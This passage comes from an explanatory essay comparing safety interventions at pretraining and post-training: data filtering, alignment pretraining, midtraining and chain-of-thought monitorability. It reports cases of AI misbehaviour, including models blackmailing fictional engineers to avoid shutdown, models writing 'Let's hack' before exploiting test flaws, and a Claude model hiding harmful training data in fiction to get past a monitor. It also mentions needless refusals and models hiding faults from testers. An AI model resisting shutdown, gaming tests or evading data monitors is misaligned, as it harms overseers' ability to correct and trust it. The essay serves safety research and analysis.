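| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers and discarded drafts | 8.4% |

Removing all the harmful text made the model less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful material cannot learn how to respond to it. When they added the warning markers only during finetuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded. This supports their claim about timing, although the model given the markers in pretraining was also trained on far more of them.

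Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The extra drafts in the safest version do take computing time for every answer, as a bounds check does each time it runs.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, introduced the rewritten text, refusals and markers at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. Starting at the beginning worked best with the draft-discarding system, but without it, models that started after 20% or 60% were usually safer. Starting earlier did not reduce ability. The average benchmark score was 37.2% for the earliest start and 35.6% for the latest, a small difference that may be chance.

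The later starts are weak support for waiting, because until then those models read only the safest text, which is a safety measure too.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Filtering works much better when the aim is to stop a model from knowing something. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can download and retrain.

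Their filter searched each document for terms on a list. The simpler version deleted every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A more careful version sent those documents to a small classifier and kept the ones it labeled harmless. The researchers estimated that the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training. The whole filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours. A training run of this size takes about 20,000 chip-hours, so the filter's share looks larger when measured in chip time, at about 15%, though part of the work ran on ordinary processors and a developer can reuse the result.

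The filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by finetuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, but the models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps. The best earlier defences, which developers add in post-training, had failed within several hundred steps. Finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one of those defences but had no effect on the filtered models.

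A determined attacker could train for longer, since this attack needed only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good text to train on would be harder. The collection they used and its tests had cost its makers over $200,000. The filter also doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous document in the prompt. A post-training defence helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood finetuning combined with documents in the prompt.

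The type of content removed may explain why filtering helped here but made Maini's models worse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents doesn't learn the facts. A model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes from almost anywhere in its training data, because neither requires rare knowledge. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both results.

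### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to influence a model's choices by changing how its training data portrayed AI. They generated millions of articles, stories and textbook passages in which AI systems face a temptation, such as a chance to avoid being shut down, and behave well. These made up about 1% of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The researchers then gave the model thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable action.

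An ordinary pretrained model chose the unacceptable action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the documents. In scenarios without matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. After both models received the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9% respectively.

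The documents reduced average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues call this minimal, but on one set of easy science questions the score fell from 85% to 74%. They ran each version only once, so some of the loss may be chance.

Adding the documents late worked nearly as well. After post-training, a model trained on them throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on them only in an extra stage, the last 1 billion of about 550 billion tokens. The second model lost two points of ability, while the first lost four. If computing time is proportional to data, the extra stage would take about 36 of the 20,000 chip-hours that a full run requires. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by adding this stage to an existing model instead of starting again.

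The experiment provides weaker evidence on how building safety into the first stage compares with good post-training. Tice and colleagues used post-training examples that mostly concerned misuse by people, while the test scenarios concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. They also left out the heavy reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

### How 164 examples changed a model's choices

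Training on such documents between pretraining and post-training is called alignment midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how well its effects last in models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses a crew for a trading voyage. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

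The researchers then finetuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit pointed to the same crew. In later tests where the two conflicted, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that explicitly favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, the model still recited the charter and claimed to prefer it.

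Models also often failed to follow rules that their training described but did not include as practice. Midtraining raised the largest model's compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%. In a different model, reinforcement learning weakened the effect of midtraining: the gain in charter-following was 34 percentage points after supervised finetuning, but only 8 points after reinforcement learning.

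Baines and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do better with methods they have not published. They cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that some effects do survive reinforcement learning. Anthropic did that work after tests in which models from several companies blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down.

These results are compatible with Maini's. The safety that Maini and colleagues had built in survived later training on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with refusing harmful requests, whereas the 164 examples contradicted the model's earlier training data. Early training seems to protect a model much better against later training on unrelated material than against later training that contradicts it. O'Brien's filter may have held up for so long because missing facts are harder to restore than a motive is to change.

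### Why developers like to fix things last

Post-training is far easier to revise than pretraining. Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens for supervised finetuning, less than 1% of the tokens the model had already been trained on. A developer who finds a fault at this stage can change the examples and try again. Experiments with pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to produce feedback, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

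AI agents can now do some of this revision themselves. Anthropic had agents develop post-training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to get around a model's rules. The methods improved safety scores and preserved the abilities Anthropic measured, though it warns that they may have damaged others. The best method worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

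Repeated fixes can also mislead the people who make them. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns that a model may learn to pass the particular tests that revealed its faults, or even to hide its faults. The paper proposes predicting such failures from the training data before training. When its researchers used their predictions to edit real post-training data, models trained on the edited data often did better on multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether their behaviour improved.

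None of these experiments isolates how much ordinary safety post-training reduces a model's ability, so they can't show which stage would reduce it less. The clearest sign of a reduction is needless refusal, as when Claude Fable 5 turned down harmless tasks.

### Training data that passes inspection

Building safety into the data requires knowing which data is unsafe. Researchers at Anthropic tested this by instructing a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave. The data had to get past a monitor like those the company uses on its real training data, which Claude could practise against. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

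They deliberately made the contest one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences. But harmful data can also get through when nobody has designed it to. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes models that became broadly misaligned after training on false statements of fact. A standard safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset, and a language model judging harmfulness flagged at most 1.2%. For 11 of 12 false facts, the model became less misaligned when the text described a world in which the fact was true.

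Unlike a bounds check, a data filter has to classify each document without information about what a model will learn from thousands of similar ones. Filters therefore suit dangers that people can recognise by reading a document, such as a method for making a virus more infectious. To find other dangers, developers have to test the trained model. In *Knowingly Wrong*, the misbehaviour was broad enough for standard tests to detect. The limits of filtering affect both early and late training, since both depend on data, but replacing a bad dataset costs much less in post-training.

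### Reasoning that people can read

Current models have a useful safety property that developers could lose. Before answering a hard question, they usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary language. A person or another program can read this text for signs of trouble. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Baines and colleagues learned from such text that their model sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing profit anyway.

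*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why some of a model's reasoning can be read in the text it writes. Most leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of processing layers. To do a calculation with more steps than that, a model has to store intermediate results in the text it writes. That text is usually readable because models are pretrained largely on human language. It is still an incomplete record, and a model can do simpler reasoning without writing it down.

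Several changes could make the notes a model writes as it reasons less readable. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the notes in clear English. Training a model to write shorter or less offensive notes may make them a less faithful account of how it reached its answer. New designs could let a model reason in long lists of numbers, with no text.

The paper recommends that developers measure how well others can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. Its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but they signed as individuals, so it doesn't commit their employers to anything. These recommendations are closer to CISA's voluntary roadmaps than to the Ada mandate. The paper also argues against an unconditional promise to leave models' reasoning as it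 is, because training the reasoning directly might make models safer.

Measuring the readability of a model's reasoning takes little effort. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) supplies a prompt that any capable language model can use to grade whether a reader could follow the reasoning and whether it covers what the answer required. Preserving readability could be a much greater burden. Korbak and colleagues note that a developer might, for example, have to give up a new design or the latest version of a model whose reasoning became obscure during training. They don't estimate the size of these losses, which would depend on how much better the unreadable alternative was.

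Recovering readable reasoning after it has been lost might require a second model to translate the first one's reasoning into text, an option that *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) mentions. Someone would then have to check that the translations were accurate. Keeping the information would be easier than recovering it, as with the array lengths that C discards.

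### What a new model inherits

The best argument for waiting is that leading developers replace their main AI models within months, while C code can stay in use for decades. In the earlier model of repair work, unsafe code accumulates until somebody fixes it, but an old AI model largely disappears when its successor arrives. Methods also improve quickly. In 2025 Maini and colleagues were rewriting 100 billion tokens of web text, and within a year Tice and colleagues had found that half a billion tokens at the end of pretraining could have a large effect on a different kind of misbehaviour.

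However, developers reuse existing components when they build a new model. Maini and colleagues found developers still preparing pretraining data with a toxicity classifier from 2019. Tice and Baines both used post-training data from the open project OLMo 3, and Tice's ordinary model began as one that O'Brien's team had pretrained. Researchers have good reasons to share components, and large companies may rebuild more of theirs. But sharing also passes on gaps. For example, the safety data that Tice and colleagues took from OLMo 3 lacked examples about deception and power-seeking.

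Text about AI persists too. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the training data, the rate of unacceptable choices fell from 45% to 31%. People write about what today's models do, and future models will be trained on that writing. A badly behaved model could therefore influence later ones even after its developer withdraws it, though nobody has measured this effect.

Replacing an unsafe model also works only where the developer controls the copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch every user to a safer version. Once it publishes the parameters, it can't recall downloaded copies, and people can still misuse them after it releases a better model. In this respect, open-weight models are more like C programs in factory controllers than like websites. A developer who wants such a model to lack knowledge about biological weapons has to filter the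 data before pretraining, because a few hundred steps of finetuning can remove safeguards added afterwards.
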